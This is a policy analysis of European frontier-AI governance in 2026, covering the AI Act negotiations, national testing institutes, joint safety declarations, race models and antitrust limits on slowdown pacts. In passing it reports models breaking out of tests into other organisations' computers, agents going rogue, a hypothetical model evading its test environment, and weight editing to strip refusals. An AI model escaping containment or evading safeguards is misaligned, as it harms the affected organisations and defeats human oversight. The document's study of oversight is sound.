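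On 9 November, officials from the three governments objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and the talks stalled. In a joint paper later that month, the governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI and that the law should therefore regulate uses. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards", short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. The paper called this "mandatory self-regulation" and proposed no penalties at first. Governments could add them later if developers broke the codes.

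Many observers traced the objections to two start-ups. Mistral, then seven months old, had hired Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser. He argued publicly that strict rules could put the company out of business. Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg, announced more than $500 million in funding the same week the officials objected. German ministers had praised the company as a step towards technological sovereignty.

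The evidence that the companies influenced the governments is good on access and timing, but it cannot show what the governments would have done without them. Both governments already worried about falling behind the United States, and German manufacturers had their own complaints about the Act. Italy took the same position, though it had no start-up of comparable standing.

The voting rules gave the three governments considerable influence but not a veto. Germany has about 19% of the EU's population, France 15% and Italy 13%, for a total of about 47%, but they still needed a fourth state, of any size, to block a decision.

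Losing Germany would have hurt France and Italy more than lacking a small partner such as Malta, because they would have had a much harder coalition to build. The two have only about 28% of the EU's population between them, so they would have needed at least two more states with about 7% combined. Poland and any other country would have been enough.

Spain, which was chairing the Council's talks, had little wish to push a law past the EU's three largest states, so the threat of a blocking minority alone was enough to win them concessions. The December 2023 deal kept binding duties and fines, as the Parliament wanted. In return, developers could show compliance through a code of practice, most open-source models got lighter duties, and only models above a high threshold of computing power faced the heaviest ones. Germany accepted the text in late January 2024, and ambassadors of all 27 states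 approved it on 2 February. Less than four weeks later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the Parliament who had understood the company's case to be about European independence.

Within days of the December deal, Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. France has since called for simpler rules, but it also set up its own institute for AI safety testing in January 2025. In Germany, the Bundestag passed a resolution in 2026 welcoming an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy and asking for capable, uniform supervision. The government's bill, as published by the Bundestag, would provide particular help for small firms and start-ups. Italy's 2025 law covers both supervisors and industrial funding.

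All three still want light rules, but the debate has shifted from models to the Act's duties for products. When governments reopened the Act for the digital omnibus, they postponed the rules for high-risk products but kept the duties for frontier models.

### Who can test a frontier model?

Britain has Europe's strongest public AI testing institute but no legal power to make companies submit to testing, while the EU has that power but fewer specialists.

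The UK founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the same month as the Franco-German-Italian paper. The OECD describes the institute as the first government-backed AI safety body and the model for later ones in France, the United States and elsewhere.

AISI's most important work is pre-deployment testing. Developers give AISI staff access to unreleased models. The staff measure what the models can do in dangerous areas, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and try to get around their safeguards. Developers can then fix problems before launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use.

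In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget evaluations can underestimate a model's capabilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one, so a regulator that can afford only the small test could wrongly report that the model is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that AISI has also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

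| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | France's INESIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to models | Before release, if the developer agrees | On legal demand, with fines for refusal | If the developer agrees |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, of whom about 40 work on AI safety | Drawn from its member bodies |
| Funding | £66 million a year | €46.5 million at the start | No comparable separate figure |
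| Power over companies | None | Can order changes, restrict sales and impose fines | None |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI) itself, which also says it has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the AI Office began with €46.5 million, compared with £100 million for AISI's launch, and that at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. The AI Office can get outside help, for example from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, Pisonero Hernández reported.

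INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, is a looser arrangement. The government created it without a new legal entity to connect the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a group of state experts on digital platforms. The office that coordinates national security for the prime minister helps steer it. This design saves money and puts existing specialists in contact with one another, but INESIA depends on what its members are willing to contribute and has no power to issue fines.

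Britain's access to new models depends on the goodwill of developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan told parliament that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with the companies and Washington.

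A request of that kind could not have taken away the AI Office's legal powers. But those powers work best after a company has placed a model on the EU market, when it is too late for pre-deployment testing, and the Office needs people who can interpret what they find. Britain could close part of the gap through legislation. Its government is considering whether to strengthen a cybersecurity bill so that regulators learn about near misses and loss-of-control risks in essential services, though this would still fall short of a right to inspect a frontier model.

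Cooperation between the two seems an obvious remedy, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer work among national AI safety organisations. Inspect already provides shared methods, but sharing results is harder because AISI sees unreleased models on terms that the developers accept. A company that expected its test results to reach a regulator with the power to fine it might send AISI fewer models.

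### Do national positions follow industrial interests?

If domestic AI industries determined governments' positions, countries with large developers would resist binding rules and the others would support them. France in 2023 fits this well. The UK fits in part, because it is home to Google DeepMind and relies on companies' consent for its tests. But it also pays more than 100 specialists to look for faults in that developer's models, which a wish to protect the company does not explain well. Spain, which has no private developer of the standing of France's Mistral, helped to save the binding rules. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Spain was chairing the talks and any government in the chair would have wanted a deal.

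Not every government that wants lighter rules has a major AI company to protect. Italy is the clearest example, since it sided with France and Germany without having one. Hungary has no large developer either, and its leader complains mainly that Europe is too far behind. A government can evidently want lighter rules because it hopes to have an AI industry one day.

Germany is the most informative case because its industry changed. In 2024 Aleph Alpha gave up competing to train the largest language models. The German government did not become more willing to regulate AI afterwards, at least for products, which suggests that the company was not the main reason for its position. The interests of German manufacturers are a better explanation. They put AI into cars and machines, so strict product rules cost them money, while strict duties for frontier developers fall mostly on American companies.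 A government protecting those manufacturers would relax the rules for products and leave the rules for models alone, which is roughly what the digital omnibus did.

Industry explains even less about which states appointed their supervisors on time. By June 2026, Cyprus, Malta and Italy had finished their appointments, France had not, and Estonia, whose government is known for its digital services, had named nobody. Administrative capacity and the parliamentary calendar probably matter more here than corporate lobbying.

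ASML's investment in Mistral may offer another test of whether ownership shapes policy. In September 2025 ASML, the most valuable Dutch technology company, invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder. If ownership does shape policy, the Dutch government can be expected to move closer to the French government's position on rules for models. The Dutch draft law of April 2026 covers only who will supervise AI products, so it isn't evidence either way.

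## What joint positions on AI safety have European leaders proposed?

European leaders and their advisers took seven public positions on frontier AI between mid-September and early December 2026. Most would have developers test models before release, let outsiders check the results and report serious accidents. EU law already requires much of this. The leaders agree far less on whether anyone should slow down. None of the positions binds a company or a government by itself.

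The summer's accidents, in which models broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers, had already made AI safety urgent when Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he urged competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly, accept outside evaluators on their premises, and seek a US antitrust exemption so that they could coordinate. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) objects that Europe had already written much of this into law in August 2025. That is fair for testing, but the AI Act does not place evaluators inside laboratories, exempt them from competition law or limit how fast they improve their models.

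### Von der Leyen's speech on pacing

Von der Leyen took up Amodei's theme four days later in her State of the Union address, the annual speech in which the Commission's president presents plans to the European Parliament. She warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of models that improve themselves, and she borrowed Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier". Her main argument was that the chief executives of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, as quoted in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026).

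This argument is weak on its own, because the people developing the technology disagreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed Amodei, but the day before the speech Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that competition already gives laboratories an incentive to build safely. Amodei's company is also ahead of most of its rivals, and a general slowdown might help it stay there. The summer's accidents were better evidence, and von der Leyen mentioned them too.

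European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in a speech to invite the main AI laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She asked the companies only to attend a meeting, and they would still choose their own speed. Her promise was narrower than the demand to slow down suggested by headlines such as Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. No government had voted on any of these proposals, and she pointed to the AI Act for enforcement.

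EU competition law forbids agreements between rivals that limit "technical development", and a pact among laboratories to slow down looks a lot like one. The Commission enforces this law and could help by telling companies in advance which forms of cooperation it would accept. Without that assurance, a laboratory's lawyers would probably advise it to stay out of any agreement. But the AI initiatives that the Commission published with the speech, in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), include no such guidance.

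It is unclear whether the meeting with the laboratories took place. Von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies, as Stanciuc noted on the day, and no public report of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Anthropic and OpenAI signed a joint text with several governments in Paris on 9 November, but the text was a French initiative and the Commission did not sign it.

Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale" in the speech. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had helped loosen the EU's digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed how directly she spoke about the risks, but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a credible plan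 for systems that nobody could show were under meaningful human control. Uuk's objection seems to me the most serious, since discussing support for the industry does little good if the industry decides not to slow down.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The next joint text came five days after the speech, and this time national leaders signed it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is a statement of about a page, with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, first on the list of names. The signatories make three demands:

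1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
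3. Members of the United Nations should explore a new international institution. It could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders demand mandatory testing from companies but do not commit to passing any law, although only a government can make testing mandatory. This hardly matters for the EU states among them, because the AI Act already requires developers to test. Norway, where the Act is not yet in force, would still need its own legislation.

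The demand for an international institution is the most ambitious and the vaguest. Its wording, "explore," commits nobody to anything, and the signatories do not name a threshold or explain what states would do after meeting. A capability threshold is also harder to apply than the AI Act's compute threshold, because the result depends on who tests the model and how. For example, two countries with different testing budgets could disagree about whether the same model can break into a defended network without human help. States would therefore have to agree on the tests before they could agree on the threshold.

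The leaders also cite warnings that AI development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks, but none of their three demands concerns the speed of development.

#### Who signed?

The Finnish list of 21 September names leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus von der Leyen. Eight of the countries are in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others include Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Türkiye, as well as Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa from outside Europe.

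A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The difference probably comes from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed, making 21 names besides von der Leyen's but only 20 countries. The statement remained open for endorsement, so a country could also have joined overnight. France, Austria, Italy and Poland are not on the Finnish list. Stanciuc still counted France as absent on 22 September, along with the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India.

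Britain's absence does not seem to reflect a lack of interest. Prime Minister Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI while Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies.

If the eight EU signatories voted together in the Council, they could block an amendment that removed the AI Act's testing duties, but they could not pass a stricter law on their own. They have about 38% of the EU's population, just enough for a blocking minority. Without Germany, the other seven would fall short, with about 19%. Von der Leyen's signature adds no votes in the Council, since she could speak for the Commission but not for the 19 governments that had not signed.

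If a signatory ignores the Call, nothing happens to it. The leaders set up no secretariat and fixed no date for checking progress.

### The Paris Call

France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had not joined the September text, signed a different one on 9 November. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

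The main novelty is that companies signed alongside governments. The signatories made three commitments.

The first is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. It would cover loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks and weapons. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, a government without its own institute could compare results from several models, which is hard today because developers and institutes report them differently.

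The second concerns responsibility. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights so it no longer refuses harmful requests. The signatories did not commit to a remedy for this, which is a particular problem for models whose weights anyone can download.

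The third is to share information and build early warning systems. Here governments made a firm promise to offer confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

#### The qualifying phrases

The commitment on independent testing has so many conditions that it is hard to imagine a company breaking it. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites outside testers can continue as before, while one that does not can argue that testing would be inappropriate for its model or would not fit its existing practices, and nobody else is responsible for deciding whether it is right.

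The wording on incident reporting is nearly as noncommittal. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". But the promise to disclose capabilities and known risks has no such conditions, so the drafters could clearly write a plain commitment when the companies would accept one.

Elsewhere the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. The standards are those that the authorities have "established or recognized", so the strength of the commitment depends on each country's law. In the EU it mostly repeats the duty to obey the AI Act. In Britain, where the law gives frontier developers few duties, it adds little until Parliament or a regulator sets a standard.

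In one commitment that goes beyond settled EU law, developers agreed to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act covers these stages, which is when the summer's accidents happened. The companies have therefore voluntarily accepted a requirement that the Commission might struggle to impose on models they never release. However, each company still decides when to use its shutdown mechanisms.

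#### Reconciling the lists

The Dutch government's list, published the morning after the signing, names nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only Finland, France and the Netherlands are in the EU. The list also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

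Early press coverage gave different figures. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies. Late signatures could explain the rise from six countries to nine, but not the drop from ten companies to nine, so the early lists were probably provisional. The Dutch list is the better source because it comes from a government that signed.

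Google and Meta are missing from the Paris text, although Google's Gemini models are among the strongest available. For companies that had already signed the Code of Practice, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the new testing commitment is weaker than their existing one, because the Code's rule on outside evaluators is stricter than anything in the Paris text.

Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are the only European countries that signed both the Call for Control in September and the Paris Call in November. Germany and Spain signed only the first, and France only the second. I doubt this reflects a split between a stricter German-led group and a French group closer to industry, although the difference in wording would fit one. The Paris Call cites the Call for Control approvingly, and two EU governments signed both. Who was invited and who could be in Paris that Monday may explain the difference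 in signatories just as much. More importantly, 18 of the EU's 27 states, including Italy and Poland, signed neither.

### What did the 27 leaders agree in Dublin?

The Dublin summit four days later, which all the EU's leaders attended, was the first chance to bring in those 18 governments, but the leaders did not take it. António Costa, who chairs the European Council, stressed the importance of supervision and of international cooperation on AI governance, Xinhua reported. He said the EU would return to the issue in February 2027 and make AI's effects on society a central theme of its Social Summit that year. The leaders gave more attention to investment, and the reported results of the meeting include no position on pacing, testing before release or the proposed international institution.

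Leaders usually end informal meetings like this one without formal conclusions, so the lack of a text does not show that they disagreed. Even so, by February they will have gone five months without taking a position on pacing, which von der Leyen called for in September.

### The advisers' version of pacing

Three days after Dublin, two groups that advise the Commission proposed a different form of pacing. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommend that lower-risk applications move faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse get stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards.

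Amodei wanted laboratories to improve their models more slowly. The advisers would instead set the pace of deployment, mainly according to how a model is used. The same model might go into a translation service quickly but into a power station's control room only after long testing. Their approach fits the AI Act, which also sorts uses by risk, and the EU could apply much of it without agreement from the United States or China. It would do less than Amodei's proposal to address accidents during testing, like those of the summer.

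The advisers also argue that Europe should be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. They want developers and regulators to learn from near misses as well as accidents. They also warn against compromising existing legislation, an apparent criticism of the digital omnibus, which had taken effect less than four months earlier. The Commission does not have to follow this advice.

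### Hungary's proposal and the ministers in Brussels

Hungary's government has made the most intrusive proposal of the period. In October it published an informal discussion paper whose proposals included a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would join a developer's work while the developer was building and testing a model, assess the risks, and intervene if necessary. Bede (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, reports that the team could slow or stop the development of models it judged too risky.

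FAST would differ from the AI Office mainly by seeing the model earlier, while the developer could still change it easily. For example, if FAST experts noticed that a half-trained model had begun to get around the limits of its test environment, they could delay the next stage of training until the company had fixed the environment. None of the other proposals would let a European official delay training in this way.

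Keeping just four experts in each of five laboratories would take 20 skilled people, about half the number who work on AI safety at the AI Office. They would have to work mostly in the United States, where most frontier laboratories are. An American company could refuse them entry unless Europe made their access a condition for selling the model in the EU. It is unclear whether Europe has enough influence to insist on this.

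Hungary has no large model developer, so it would bear little of the direct cost if FAST delayed one. But its government also wants Europe to catch up in AI, and evidently doesn't see strict oversight of laboratories as an obstacle to that.

Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, repeated the proposal on 1 December, when EU telecommunications ministers met in Brussels. He wanted the EU to act together and initiate an international agreement on the safe development of AI. Voluntary promises by companies were not enough, he argued, and it was time to move beyond studies and ministerial statements. He added that Amodei had just made similar proposals in a second essay, which would involve outside experts in development and testing.

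EU ministers' remarks that day, as retold in Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), were less united than Politico's report of a call for a global safety pact suggests. Anne Le Hénanff of France wanted Europe to take a more active part in writing international rules. Liisa-Ly Pakosta of Estonia thought that AI propaganda and autonomous weapons needed a global approach. Dariusz Standerski of Poland argued that Europe needed investment and automatic responses to cyberattacks as well as legislation. Virkkunen, speaking for the Commission, stressed cybersecurity and coordination between governments and businesses.

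In this account, only Tanács asked the EU to start negotiating an agreement. The others agreed that the problem is international but described different problems, including autonomous weapons, which would fall outside the AI Act. They commented separately to a news organisation, so no minister had to accept another's wording. The comments show that four governments with quite different industries were willing to talk publicly about international action in the same week, but they do not amount to a common position.

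### Which demands would need new law or a treaty?

Testing before release needs the least new agreement, because developers must already evaluate models with systemic risk before selling them in the EU. Better enforcement of that requirement would do more than another declaration.

The Code of Practice requires only the companies that signed it to use outside evaluators for independent testing, and it allows exceptions. The Commission could work with the signatories to narrow those exceptions. The EU would probably have to amend the AI Act to bind every provider, and some governments may hesitate to reopen a law they have just finished revising.

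Von der Leyen's plan for early warning with Canada and Britain could start without a new law, by sharing incident reports. Developers must already send these reports to the AI Office, and Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators once the two sides have an arrangement to protect it. Near misses are harder to share because the Act covers serious incidents, and a company that catches a model partway through an escape may not have to report it.

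An international institution with its own capability thresholds would need a treaty to have binding powers. Despite the unanimity rule for foreign policy, the Council can usually authorise and approve a treaty by qualified majority when it covers matters that the EU already regulates for its own market. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the Commission negotiated for the EU and signed in September 2024, is a precedent. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU and with more members.) A treaty on testing and incident reports could probably follow the same route, but one that also limited military AI would need every EU government's consent.

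Pacing is furthest from existing law. Amodei's second essay included a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a new frontier model, so that the company can check the model's safety. The EU could require a waiting period by law for models sold in Europe, but European customers would then get new models later than everyone else, and the company could still use the model internally during the wait, perhaps to build the next one. To slow development itself, Europe would need the cooperation of the country where the company operates, which for most frontier developers is the United States or China. Neither country has signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

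The table compares the proposals with the AI Act. It leaves out the Dublin summit and the ministers' remarks of 1 December, except for Hungary's proposal, because they were too general to compare. A dash means that the proposal, or the published account of it, does not cover the point.

| | Mandatory testing | Independent access | Incident reporting | Capability thresholds | Pacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
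| AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, by the developer | AI Office on demand; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations; extra duties follow | None |
| Von der Leyen's speech | Relies on the AI Act | Joint work on evaluation with partner countries | Joint early warning | – | Support for the industry's own efforts |
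| Call for Control | Yes, before release | Yes, with "sufficient access" | Shared reporting of serious incidents | States would meet when models cross them; no levels set | None |
| Paris Call | Compliance with national standards | "Where appropriate" | More sharing; a new mechanism only to be explored | – | Ability to shut models down, but no limit on speed |
| Hungary's FAST | Assessment during development and testing | EU experts, before release | – | – | Experts could slow or stop a risky model |
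| EU science and ethics advisers | Stronger for high-risk deployments | Evaluation independent of developers | Yes, including near misses | – | Faster or slower according to risk |
| Needed to go beyond current EU law | Little, apart from enforcement | An amendment to bind every provider | Confidentiality arrangements with partners; new law for near misses | A treaty, for thresholds shared with other states | New EU law for models sold in Europe; a treaty for development elsewhere |

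## Why might a state or company refuse or abandon a common position?

Most of the 2026 proposals carry no penalty, so whether a government or company keeps to them depends largely on what it would gain by leaving. It can gain by leaving even if it would prefer that everyone, including itself, stayed. It can also have good reasons to refuse that are unrelated to competition.

### Two states and one temptation

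In an example with invented numbers, states A and B each start with 10 units of welfare and choose strict or loose oversight of AI developers. If only one loosens oversight, 3 units of investment move to it from the strict state. The added risk from each state that loosens lowers welfare by 2 units in both states, because a dangerous model can do damage across borders.

If A loosens alone, it ends with 11 (10 + 3 − 2) and B with 5 (10 − 3 − 2). If both loosen, no investment moves and each ends with 6 (10 − 2 − 2). The table gives A's results in this version and two variations. B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

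| Version | Both strict | Only A loosens | Only B loosens | Both loosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Penalty of 2 for loosening | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Risk cost of 4, no penalty | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

In the original version, A does better by loosening, whatever B does. It gets 11 rather than 10 if B is strict, and 6 rather than 5 if B is loose. B faces the same choice, so both loosen and get 6 each when they could have had 10. A state that loosens gains 3 in investment and loses 2 to added risk, while its neighbour loses 5. This is a collective-action problem, and it can arise even when both governments judge the danger correctly.

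A penalty of 2 for loosening oversight makes strict oversight the better choice for A whatever B does. If B stays strict, A gets 9 by loosening and 10 by staying strict; if B loosens, A gets 4 by loosening and 5 by staying strict. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, provided A expects to receive it. If A thinks it has only a one-in-three chance of being punished, the expected penalty is about 0.7, which is too small to deter it.

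Raising the risk cost from 2 to 4 has the same effect without a penalty, because each state's own share of the risk now outweighs the investment it could win by loosening. A does better by keeping its rules whether B keeps its own (10 instead of 9) or has already loosened them (3 instead of 2). A frightening accident could therefore hold a common position together better than a treaty with weak enforcement, as long as governments believe the danger is real and that they would suffer from it themselves.

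### What the example leaves out

Real governments are uncertain about the risk. If government A thinks the harm is 2 and government B thinks it is 4, A loosens its rules and B keeps its rules strict, even though they are looking at the same models.

States also differ in how much they could gain by loosening their rules. France has surplus nuclear power, so it could probably attract more data centres this way than a country whose grid has no spare capacity. A penalty that deters that country might therefore not deter France.

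The two states choose only once, but European governments deal with each other every year. Suppose each state would respond to a breach by permanently loosening its own rules. A state that breaks the agreement then gains 1 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year, because it gets 6 instead of 10. It should stay strict if it values each year at more than a fifth of the year before, which even a government facing an election probably does. Secrecy weakens this incentive. A government that values each year at half the previous one has reason to stay strict only if its partner would notice a breach within two years.

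The largest omission is developers outside Europe. Suppose a third country keeps loose rules whatever Europe does and draws 3 units of investment from each strict European state. Two European states then have 5 each if both are strict (10 − 3 − 2) and 4 each if both loosen (10 − 6). They still do better by staying strict together, but the benefit has fallen from 4 to 1. If the outside country could draw more than 4 from each, they would do better to loosen together. Whether safety rules move investment on anything like this scale is an empirical question.

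### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a harsher contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. They made these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins.
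- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is "enmity": at 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Take n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and it now runs an extra risk ε in that case, which costs ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

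s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. If capability matters more than cutting corners (a high μ), teams take more care. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
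| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to choose its precautions for the average case. This is a problem for the Paris Call, whose signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a shared repository, because each laboratory could use those results to work out how close its rivals are. However, the model only covers information about capability. Companies also learn about dangers from incident reports, which might make them more careful. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

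They suggested building trust, merging projects, and making agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium, and did not conclude that the race is inevitable.

### Can rivals cooperate anyway?

Critics of the model mostly dispute its assumptions. In the model, precautions only slow a team down. A reader in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that teams need some safety for their products to work at all. For example, a company that sells coding agents loses customers if its agents delete their files. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Both changes would make the race less reckless.

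In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, call the idea that AI development has a definite endpoint speculative. They think companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the race has no end, companies deal with each other repeatedly and can reward or punish one another, as in the repeated version of the two-state example. However, a definite endpoint seems more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2019, because laboratories now use their models to help build the next ones, and rivals might never catch up with a company that gains a large enough lead in that process.

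Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and the two-state example can illustrate four of them. *Shared upside* is the 10 that each state gets when both are strict. *Shared downside* is the fall to 6 when both loosen. *Low exposure* means losing little if the other side cheats, so the strict state's 5 would need to be higher. *Low advantage* means gaining little by cheating, so the 11 would need to be lower. The fifth condition, *high trust*, has no number in the example because A is tempted to loosen even if it is certain that B will stay strict. Trust matters more in practice than in the example, since many companies would accept some delay if they believed their rivals were delaying too.

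Their remedies are to correct misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open development to more oversight, and reward companies that follow safety standards. They also warn that treating companies as interested only in profit can make them behave that way. That warning seems right about rhetoric, but gives a government little to rely on when a company's next funding round depends on releasing a model first.

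### Why companies are harder to hold together

A company usually bears less of the harm from its accidents than a state does. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the patients and the hospital suffer first, and the developer pays only as much as courts, regulators and customers make it pay. Askell and colleagues add that customers can rarely judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't easily reward a careful developer. In the example, the company's own risk cost may be well below 2.

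Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the leading laboratories could have slowed down on their own at any time. They identify domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. At least one large developer doesn't want to join. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, identifies the obvious holdout as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose company could take customers from any rivals that paused.

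Still, companies do change their positions. In May 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI urged US senators to avoid rules that could slow America in its race with China (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). In July 2026, after two OpenAI agents went rogue, he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). This seems to fit the third row of the first table, where a higher estimate of the risk changes the choice. But the White House was also days away from its deadline for an AI safety framework, which gave OpenAI a political reason to sound cooperative.

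Companies can adopt the same commitment without a formal agreement. Dario Amodei said in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Within a day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Each company can keep this promise alone, and the evaluators can tell the public if it doesn't. A promise to train models more slowly is much harder for outsiders to check and hurts a company more if its rivals don't do the same, which is why Amodei wanted permission for the companies to coordinate.

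### How a slowdown pact could breach EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains how this applies to cooperation among AI developers. A gentlemen's agreement can count, and so can a partial deal reached during negotiations, even if the companies never carry it out. The prohibition also covers American companies with customers in the EU.

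Some agreements are so likely to harm competition that the Commission does not have to prove that they did. Hua and Belfield's examples include payments to delay a rival's product and limits on output. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments*, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a finding in October 2025 that two drug companies had broken Article 101 with a deal that delayed a generic medicine. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release new models for six months, they too would be delaying products that customers want.

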